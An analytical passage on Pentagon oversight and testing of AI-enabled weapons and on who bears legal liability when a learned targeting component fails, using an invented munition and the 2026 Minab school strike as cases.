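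### The Responsible AI program

The Chief Digital and AI Office, now the Super Intelligence Office, sets the guidance for the department's Responsible AI program, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out. In its October 2026 review, GAO found that the office was having trouble with staffing and coordination. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI posts as of February.

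The department's Responsible AI Working Council is supposed to let the services and agencies solve problems together. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes GAO's findings. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting other organizations' practices while it built its own system of AI governance. With bought-in models, the Army could learn through such a forum that the Air Force has found a fault in a base model they both use. The council is meeting again but has no charter setting out members' responsibilities. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to define roles and a meeting schedule and to address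 a staffing shortage.

The office has also moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025 its head reported to the deputy secretary of defense, but now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Within the office, the Responsible AI Division is responsible for speeding up adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring while reducing policy barriers. Testing can help adoption by giving troops a reason to trust a tool, but the division's aims conflict when a test shows that a popular tool isn't ready, and it then needs enough people and authority to say so.

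#### What ten answers can show

GAO's survey covered one use of AI in each of ten parts of the department, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four of ten officials reported no requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure about monitoring. NPR reported that the projects included weapons for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage. Some therefore closely resembled the invented munition.

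The survey shows that such gaps exist, including in projects that the department knew GAO was examining, but not how common they are. GAO selected the ten projects rather than drawing them at random, so the four with gaps can't be used to estimate the share among the department's 378 uses. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 12% to 74%.

The answers also describe paperwork and plans rather than what projects did in practice. A project may test carefully without a matching requirement, or have all the right requirements and never check whether it meets them. Officials have more reason to overstate a project's safeguards than to invent a gap, so their admissions of gaps are probably more reliable than their reassurances. To learn how common the gaps are among weapons with bought-in models, GAO would need a list of those weapons, a random sample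 from it, and the test records for that sample.

### Who will test for the Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for a new command that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. It is supposed to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. Officials are due to talk to Congress by the end of December about the command's proposed powers to buy weapons.

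The department plans to spend heavily on such weapons. Its 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for a separate organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from about $226 million in 2026. That is nearly 500 times the request for DOT&E, but all but $1 billion depends on Congress approving money outside the annual spending bills.

No public document appears to settle who will test the new command's weapons. The Senate's draft authorization act for fiscal 2027 would make the commander of a possible organization called RASCOM the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation. But the Senate committee reported the bill in June, before Hegseth announced his plan, and it is unclear whether the clause would apply to his command.

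The new command might put one commander in charge of both buying autonomous weapons and judging whether they work. The military services already do both, but they keep their operational testers separate from their program offices, and DOT&E oversees the testing of weapons on its list. The new command could copy that arrangement. The same Senate draft would make DOT&E responsible for autonomous weapons, a large new duty for an office with 45 civilian posts. If Congress does not pass legislation for the command, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers to it, according to the memo. The testing arrangements could then rest on an internal order that the next secretary could change.

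### Speed against undocumented faults

The case for leaner oversight is strongest where DOT&E repeats work that competent service testers have already done. If the Army's testers have tested the munition fairly and DOT&E then takes three months to review the same results, troops get the munition three months later and may gain nothing from the wait. But GAO found in 2015 that DOT&E's oversight had caused few significant disputes and only limited increases in programs' costs and schedules. That finding predates today's rapidly retrained models, for which the same delay could do more harm. The department has not published an estimate of how much sooner any weapon reached troops because of the 2025 cuts.

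DOT&E's staff warn of the opposite danger, that weapons will reach troops with faults that nobody has documented. Military Times notes that GAO identified this as a risk but did not confirm a case. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, because the office that would document the faults has lost most of its posts. The staff have an interest in defending their office, but they know firsthand whether they understand the programs assigned to them. Faults in a learned component are especially easy to miss, because a recognizer can perform well in every trial that an inexperienced official thinks to request.

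The evidence so far supports the warning better than the promised gain in speed, at least for bought-in models. The government has documented the loss of staff, expertise and data access, but not the time saved. Some of the old posts may still have been unnecessary. DOT&E could probably leave oversight of a well-tested radio to the Army and concentrate on weapons whose suppliers can't or won't explain how they trained a component that chooses targets.

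Much of the information needed to settle the argument should already be in government files:

- **Delay.** How many days did each program wait for a DOT&E decision, and how many of those days postponed fielding? Contractors and program offices often run late for other reasons, and those days should not count.
- **Disagreement.** How often did DOT&E reach a different conclusion from the service's own testers, and which of them did experience in the field later support?
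- **Late faults.** How many serious faults did troops find in weapons on the oversight list, in weapons DOT&E removed from it, and in middle-tier weapons that were never on it? A fair comparison would match weapons of similar type and age, since some programs left the list only after they had finished testing.
- **Suppliers' figures.** For each learned component, how far did the accuracy measured by government testers fall below the accuracy advertised by the supplier?

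The last comparison is the most direct test of whether contractors' evidence needs independent checking. It would take little extra work for any recognizer that the government has already tested on its own images.

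## Who bears the loss when a learned component fails

If these checks miss a fault in the munition's recognizer, someone may be hurt, and the law then determines who pays. A company that expects to pay also has a reason to look for faults before anyone is hurt.

In the invented example, the subcontractor retrains the recognizer on images of snow-covered tanks, and the new version more often mistakes trucks on sand for tanks. An operator sends a munition over a desert in autonomous mode. It dives on an American supply truck, injures the soldier driving it and kills a local farmer on a passing tractor. The Army loses the truck and stops using its other 400 munitions until someone repairs the recognizer.

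### The injured soldier

A soldier injured on duty when a learned component fails cannot sue the Army. People can sue the US government only where Congress allows it, and the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many suits over negligence by federal employees. But in *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the act does not cover injuries service members suffer in the course of their service. The soldier gets medical care and disability benefits without proving fault, but no damages from the government.

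Under state law, a person hurt by a defective product can generally sue its manufacturer. Weapons companies' main protection against such suits is the government contractor defense, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988).

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the manufacturer, Sikorsky, had designed the escape hatch badly, since it opened outward against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000. By five votes to four, the Court ruled that state law cannot make a supplier pay for a design defect in military equipment when three conditions hold:

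- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to those specifications.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that choosing a weapon's design often means trading safety against combat effectiveness. Congress had already barred suits against the government over discretionary choices of this kind. If injured people could sue the manufacturer instead, the manufacturer would raise its prices, and the government would pay for the choice anyway.

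### Whether an accuracy target is a precise specification

The munition's contract might require the recognizer to find 95% of tanks and to label no more than 2% of trucks as tanks. Those numbers are exact, but they probably do not specify the design precisely enough. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a contract that states an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not how to build the unit. A manufacturer could deliver that capacity and also include a safety feature that state law required, so the law would not conflict with the contract. An accuracy target similarly leaves the subcontractor free to choose the images, the base model and the training settings, and adding more pictures of trucks on sand would not have broken the contract.

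Buying a finished model weakens the defense further. The Court said the government has no significant interest in which way a helicopter's hatches open when an official orders standard helicopters by model number. The same reasoning largely applies to a recognizer sold from a catalog and to a language model that the department deploys within 30 days of its public release.

The defense is stronger where officials made a real choice about the model's behavior. The munition dives only when the recognizer's score for "tank" passes a threshold. Suppose a threshold of 0.6 finds 95% of tanks and mislabels 2% of trucks, while a threshold of 0.8 finds 85% and mislabels 0.3%. An official who compares the two and picks 0.6, because missed tanks would lead to more deaths than mislabeled trucks, has made the kind of trade-off the Court wanted to protect.

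An official's signature alone may not count as approval. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Boyle*, feared that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who lacked the expertise to notice a defect. The following year, in *Trevino v. General Dynamics*, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that a rubber stamp does not count as approval. No court appears to have applied these rules to a learned component. A judge might accept accuracy targets as precise specifications if officials had set separate ones for each kind of terrain and vehicle.

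### Conformity to an average

A single wrong strike does not show that the recognizer broke its specification, because the contract allowed some mistakes. The recognizer may even have met its target while performing badly on sand. If 10% of the test images show sand, and the recognizer mislabels 11% of trucks there and 1% elsewhere, its overall error rate is 2%. An average target makes conformity easier to prove, but it makes it harder for the integrator to argue that any official considered trucks on sand.

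The parties would have to agree on which version to test. If the Army approved the third version of the recognizer but the munition carried the fourth, the integrator would have to show that the fourth also conformed and that the contract allowed the update. The defense does not cover mistakes in production. If the contract specified correctly labeled images and the subcontractor delivered a recognizer trained on thousands of wrong labels, the soldier could argue that the product did not match its specification.

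### Dangers the integrator never learned about

Lower courts have generally read the warning condition of the defense to cover only what the company claiming it actually knew, so an integrator does not have to warn of a fault it has never heard of. If the subcontractor saw the errors on sand in its own tests and told nobody, it would lose the defense in a suit by the soldier, but the integrator would still satisfy the warning condition.

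The defense does reward a supplier for not knowing about a defect. Brennan objected that it applies however blatant or easily fixed a defect is, "so long as the contractor missed it." The majority added the warning condition so that suppliers would not hide what they knew, but the condition gives them no reason to find out more. Another appeals court had a stricter rule, which would have protected a supplier only if it had played little part in the design, or if it had warned the government of the risks and of any safer alternatives it could reasonably be expected to know, and the government had then clearly told it to go ahead. The majority rejected that rule partly because it would discourage suppliers from taking an active part in design.

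Not knowing the training data helps the integrator less with the specification, because it has to show that a government officer considered the feature that caused the harm. It can hardly do that for training images it has never seen. An integrator that obtained the images, reported the error rate on each kind of ground and got a reasoned approval would have a good chance of meeting all three conditions. The defense therefore gives a well-advised integrator some reason to ask for training records, if it believes injured people can sue it.

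### Suits over combat

For years, some companies had grounds to doubt that they could be held liable for harm in combat. The Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims against the government "arising out of the combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war. The act does not protect contractors, but some appeals courts applied the same reasoning to them. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), families of people killed when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defense system. The Ninth Circuit rejected both sets of claims. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), Iraqis who alleged abuse at Abu Ghraib prison sued the companies that had supplied interpreters and interrogators. The D.C. Circuit held that state-law claims could not be brought against a service contractor "integrated into combatant activities" under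 military command.

The Supreme Court rejected that broad protection on April 22, 2026. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries in 2016 when he confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible because it failed to supervise him and let him check out tools he used to build the bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*, the Court had to decide whether the exception for combat blocks a suit over conduct that breached the contract and violated military orders.

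In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the combatant-activities exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act did not bar the suit against Fluor. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that any protection based on the exception could cover only actions that are fairly the military's own, and the military had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor did.

After *Hencely*, the munition's integrator can no longer expect to end the case merely by showing that the injury happened in combat. It has to meet the conditions from *Boyle* or show that the soldier's complaint is really about a military decision. The military decided to send the munition over a road that American trucks used, but retraining the recognizer without checking it on sand was not a military decision. *Hencely* concerned services on a base, so courts still have to decide how it applies to weapons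 suppliers, including how much of *Koohi* remains good law.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, predicted that Fluor would blame the military, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about wartime policy. The integrator would have strong reason to do the same. A court can also dismiss a case it cannot try without exposing state secrets. In 1992 the Fifth Circuit dismissed such a case, brought by sailors and families over the Phalanx gun's failure to protect the frigate *Stark* from Iraqi missiles. A recognizer's error rates and training images could be just as secret.

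A company with a good defense may still have to go through a trial before an appeals court considers it. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held unanimously that a contractor cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects the defense that it did exactly what the government told it to do (Manfredi, 2026, *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*). The same reasoning would probably apply to the related defense from *Boyle*, and that would give injured people more power to negotiate a settlement.

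### The farmer's family

The farmer's family is in a weaker position. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat. The Foreign Claims Act lets the military pay for many accidents abroad, but generally not for harm from combat. A commander may offer a condolence payment, but the family has no right to one.

In principle, the farmer's family could sue the companies in an American court. The integrator could raise the *Boyle* defense against the family too, since the Court meant it to cover suits by civilians. A judge might have to apply the law of the country where the farmer died, which the majority in *Hencely* did not regard as unusual.

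Proving what happened would be harder. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI. A family that cannot find out whether a learned component was involved is unlikely to find out which version it was or how the subcontractor trained it.

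### The Army as buyer

The Army's own claims depend mostly on its contract. Under federal rules, once the government accepts goods, it can usually reject them later only for fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or latent defects, which a reasonable inspection would not have revealed. The subcontractor could argue that errors on sand were not latent, because a competent tester would have tried the recognizer on sand. Poor government testing would then have both missed the fault and weakened the Army's claim.

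Under a warranty, the supplier promises repairs for a fixed period after delivery, which avoids part of the dispute over who bears the loss. For a learned component, the warranty has to define a repair, because retraining may correct errors on sand and cause new ones in towns. A useful warranty would set maximum error rates for each type of terrain, apply them again after every update, and require the supplier to pay for the new tests.

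The Army probably bears the loss of its truck, because the government generally self-insures against such losses. A standard clause releases the contractor from liability when a defect in a delivered item destroys other government property after acceptance, unless the contractor's managers acted willfully or in bad faith, or insurance covers the loss. A companion clause for high-value items, normally those above $100,000 each, extends this protection to the loss of the item itself. The munition, at its invented price of $50,000, falls below that threshold, so the integrator might have to replace the munition but not the truck.

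#### Recovering from the suppliers

The integrator can recover from the subcontractor only what the subcontract and state law allow. When an integrator buys a commercial product, federal rules require it to pass down only a short list of clauses, which does not include a promise that the product suits a weapon. The subcontractor may cap its liability at the price it received. An integrator without the right to inspect the training images may be unable to prove that they caused the error.

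The research group probably pays nothing. Common open-source licenses supply software "as is" and disclaim any warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose. The soldier never agreed to the license, so its disclaimer does not bind him. But courts generally do not hold the maker of a sound, general-purpose component liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product. A group that released a vision model for any use, and never claimed it could distinguish trucks from tanks, could rely on that rule. Commercial developers may depend more on disclaimers if the department's demand for "any lawful use" stops them from excluding uses they consider unsafe.

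#### Indemnity

The government can agree in advance to cover some losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the government indemnify a contractor against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" that the contract defines, including claims by injured people that insurance does not cover. The protection can extend to subcontractors with the government's approval. It does not cover losses caused by willful misconduct or bad faith by a company's principal officials.

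Whether the integrator would be protected against the soldier's claim depends on how the contract defines the risk. "Explosion of the warhead during storage" would not cover a misidentified truck, but "selection of an unintended target" probably would. The broader wording would protect the integrator no matter how little the integrator knew about the recognizer.

#### False test reports

If a supplier lies about a model's accuracy, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If a false accuracy figure cost the Army $4 million in repairs, the supplier could owe $12 million before penalties. A subcontractor can be liable even if the integrator sent the bill, because the act covers anyone who causes another company to submit a false claim. Employees can bring these suits on the government's behalf and keep part of the money,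 which matters when only the subcontractor's engineers have seen the fault.

An honest mistake does not break this law. If an engineer accidentally left training images in the test set, the reported 95% would be wrong but not fraudulent. If a colleague pointed out the overlap and a manager sent the figure anyway, the company could be liable. The act treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, so an integrator that suspected the figure was wrong and avoided asking would also risk liability. The act therefore discourages some of the ignorance that the warning condition rewards. But any damages go mostly to the government, and none go to the soldier. If officials knew the figure was wrong and kept paying, the supplier could argue that the error had not mattered to them.

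Secrecy can also end these cases. In 1996 Nira Schwartz, a former engineer at the defense company TRW, sued under the act, alleging that TRW had exaggerated how well its software distinguished missile warheads from decoys. TRW denied this. The government declined to join her suit and later invoked the state secrets privilege, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003.

### Where the money ends up

Suppose the soldier wins and a jury orders the integrator to pay $5 million. The subcontract caps the subcontractor's share at $1 million, and the research group owes nothing. The integrator cannot make the Army contribute, even if the operator was careless, because the Supreme Court applied *Feres* to such claims in *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977). The integrator and its insurer pay the remaining $4 million unless the contract includes an indemnity. If the integrator recovers that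 $4 million by raising the price of its next 10,000 munitions, the Army pays an extra $400 for each.

| Loss | Who might pay | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier's injuries | Government benefits; the integrator or subcontractor if their defense fails | Taxpayers pay part, and the soldier bears the rest unless he wins in court |
| Farmer's death | A commander, at his or her discretion; the companies in theory | The family bears most of it |
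| Army truck | The integrator, if its managers acted in bad faith | The Army |
| Repair of the other munitions | The integrator, under a warranty or a claim for latent defects | The integrator during the warranty, and then probably the Army |
| Damages the integrator pays | The subcontractor up to its cap; an insurer; the government under an indemnity | The integrator at first, and the Army later through higher prices |

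The subcontractor knows the most about the retraining but risks no more than $1 million, and the research group risks almost nothing. The Army bears much of the financial loss. It can reduce the risk by testing the munition and choosing where to use it, but it cannot correct training data it has never seen.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The worst recent case of disputed responsibility involved a targeting aid, not an autonomous weapon. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The military used the Maven Smart System, command and intelligence software from the data company Palantir, in the first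 day's strikes.

The Minab school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's coverage of the military's investigation, reports that some analysts noticed these changes but the information did not reach the main targeting database. On this account, the central error was an outdated record, which could have misled a human planner as well. It is still disputed how far software made people less likely to catch the error.

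Early reports mostly blamed people, not technology, for the strike on the Minab school. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and probably reflected a common human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cited sources who blamed people. Accounts in September gave AI more of the blame. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that the review had found three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to staff working to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. CNN's sources pointed to a human decision, saying that staff, for the sake of "expediency," had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the target-development platform contained alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence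 warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

The companies accept no blame. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's Claude was part of the system, but reports disagree about what it did. The Decoder, a technology news site, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says that it does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Anthropic cannot see how the department uses an installed model, so it has little evidence to offer an investigator.

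Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April. The department had not released them by November 26, according to O'Connor. An official later attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further study, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. Lawmakers demanded the complete, unredacted investigation in a July 13 letter posted by Senator Schiff's office (2026). AP (2026) noted that month that the administration had not directly accepted blame. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the preliminary findings already showed a violation of the laws of war, not "a blameless mistake," because the military had failed to take all feasible precautions.

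No court appears to have ruled on anyone's liability for the strike. The families would face the same difficulty as the farmer's family in suing the government. A claim against a supplier would depend on facts in the unreleased findings. If officers saw an alert and went ahead, that was the military's own decision, and the supplier would probably be protected even after *Hencely*. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note never reached the planners because two systems did not share data. If so, the case would be harder. The supplier might argue that the government chose which systems to connect, and the families might answer that the contract did not mention the missing connection, as with the air conditioner's safety feature.

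Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that protect civilians, and so do not get them. Palantir has since begun to emphasize civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). If buyers start to specify these features, a supplier that leaves one out will have broken its contract.

### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it

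In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For the munition, that party depends on the fault. The subcontractor could most cheaply have added pictures of trucks on sand. The integrator could have tested the new version before delivering it. If the munition had hit the truck because a commander used it on a road full of American vehicles, the Army could have avoided the accident at almost no cost.

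Two changes to the law would reward companies that investigate. Congress or the courts could treat a supplier as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, so an integrator that never asked how the recognizer performed on sand would lose its defense. Congress could also limit the release from liability for lost government property to suppliers that hand over their test results.

The main objection is that suppliers would refuse military work or charge much more for it. The majority in *Boyle* expected contractors to do one or the other if courts held them liable for designs that the government had ordered. After *Hencely*, contractors were preparing to reconsider how they handle risk and set prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

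A supplier's size affects whether it can bear the loss. A $5 million judgment spread over 10,000 munitions adds $500 to a price of $50,000, which a large integrator could absorb. A subcontractor that earns $1,000 from each recognizer would lose half its revenue from those munitions, and it might well leave the market or go bankrupt. It therefore makes more sense for the soldier to recover from the integrator, which can buy insurance and demand records from its suppliers. The subcontractor's liability could stay capped unless it hid a fault it knew about. The government could indemnify losses above a fixed amount, but only for companies that had documented the model and reported its known failures.

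That arrangement would not help if the fault was in an undocumented base model, since neither company could have found it by asking. It would also do little for foreign civilians, who would need Congress to give them a right to compensation. Congress could do so without deciding which company was at fault.

### What would settle the argument about suppliers

There is little evidence on how many suppliers would leave. The majority in *Hencely* noted that the Department of Defense warned contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's immunity to protect them from liability for their own actions. Companies kept working in war zones, but this is weak evidence that suppliers would stay, because *Saleh* gave some of them broader protection the following year.

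*Hencely* removed that protection on April 22, 2026, so the department can measure the effect. It could compare bids for support work in war zones before and after that date, using similar work inside the United States as a control. If the number of bidders held steady and prices rose by 1% or 2%, the warnings about an exodus would look exaggerated. If a third of the bidders withdrew, Congress would have good reason to set a cap. Support contractors are not AI companies, so to learn about model developers, program offices would have to record which ones declined to bid and whether they cited liability.

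How to divide liability also depends on what usually causes these failures. The incident repository proposed in the Senate could help if each entry recorded whether the failure came from the training, integration or use of the weapon. If most failures came from training, there would be a strong case for making developers pay more. New duties for suppliers would prevent few failures, however, if most came from commanders using weapons outside their tested conditions. The Minab findings could provide an early entry by showing whether planners saw a warning and who decided which databases their software would search.
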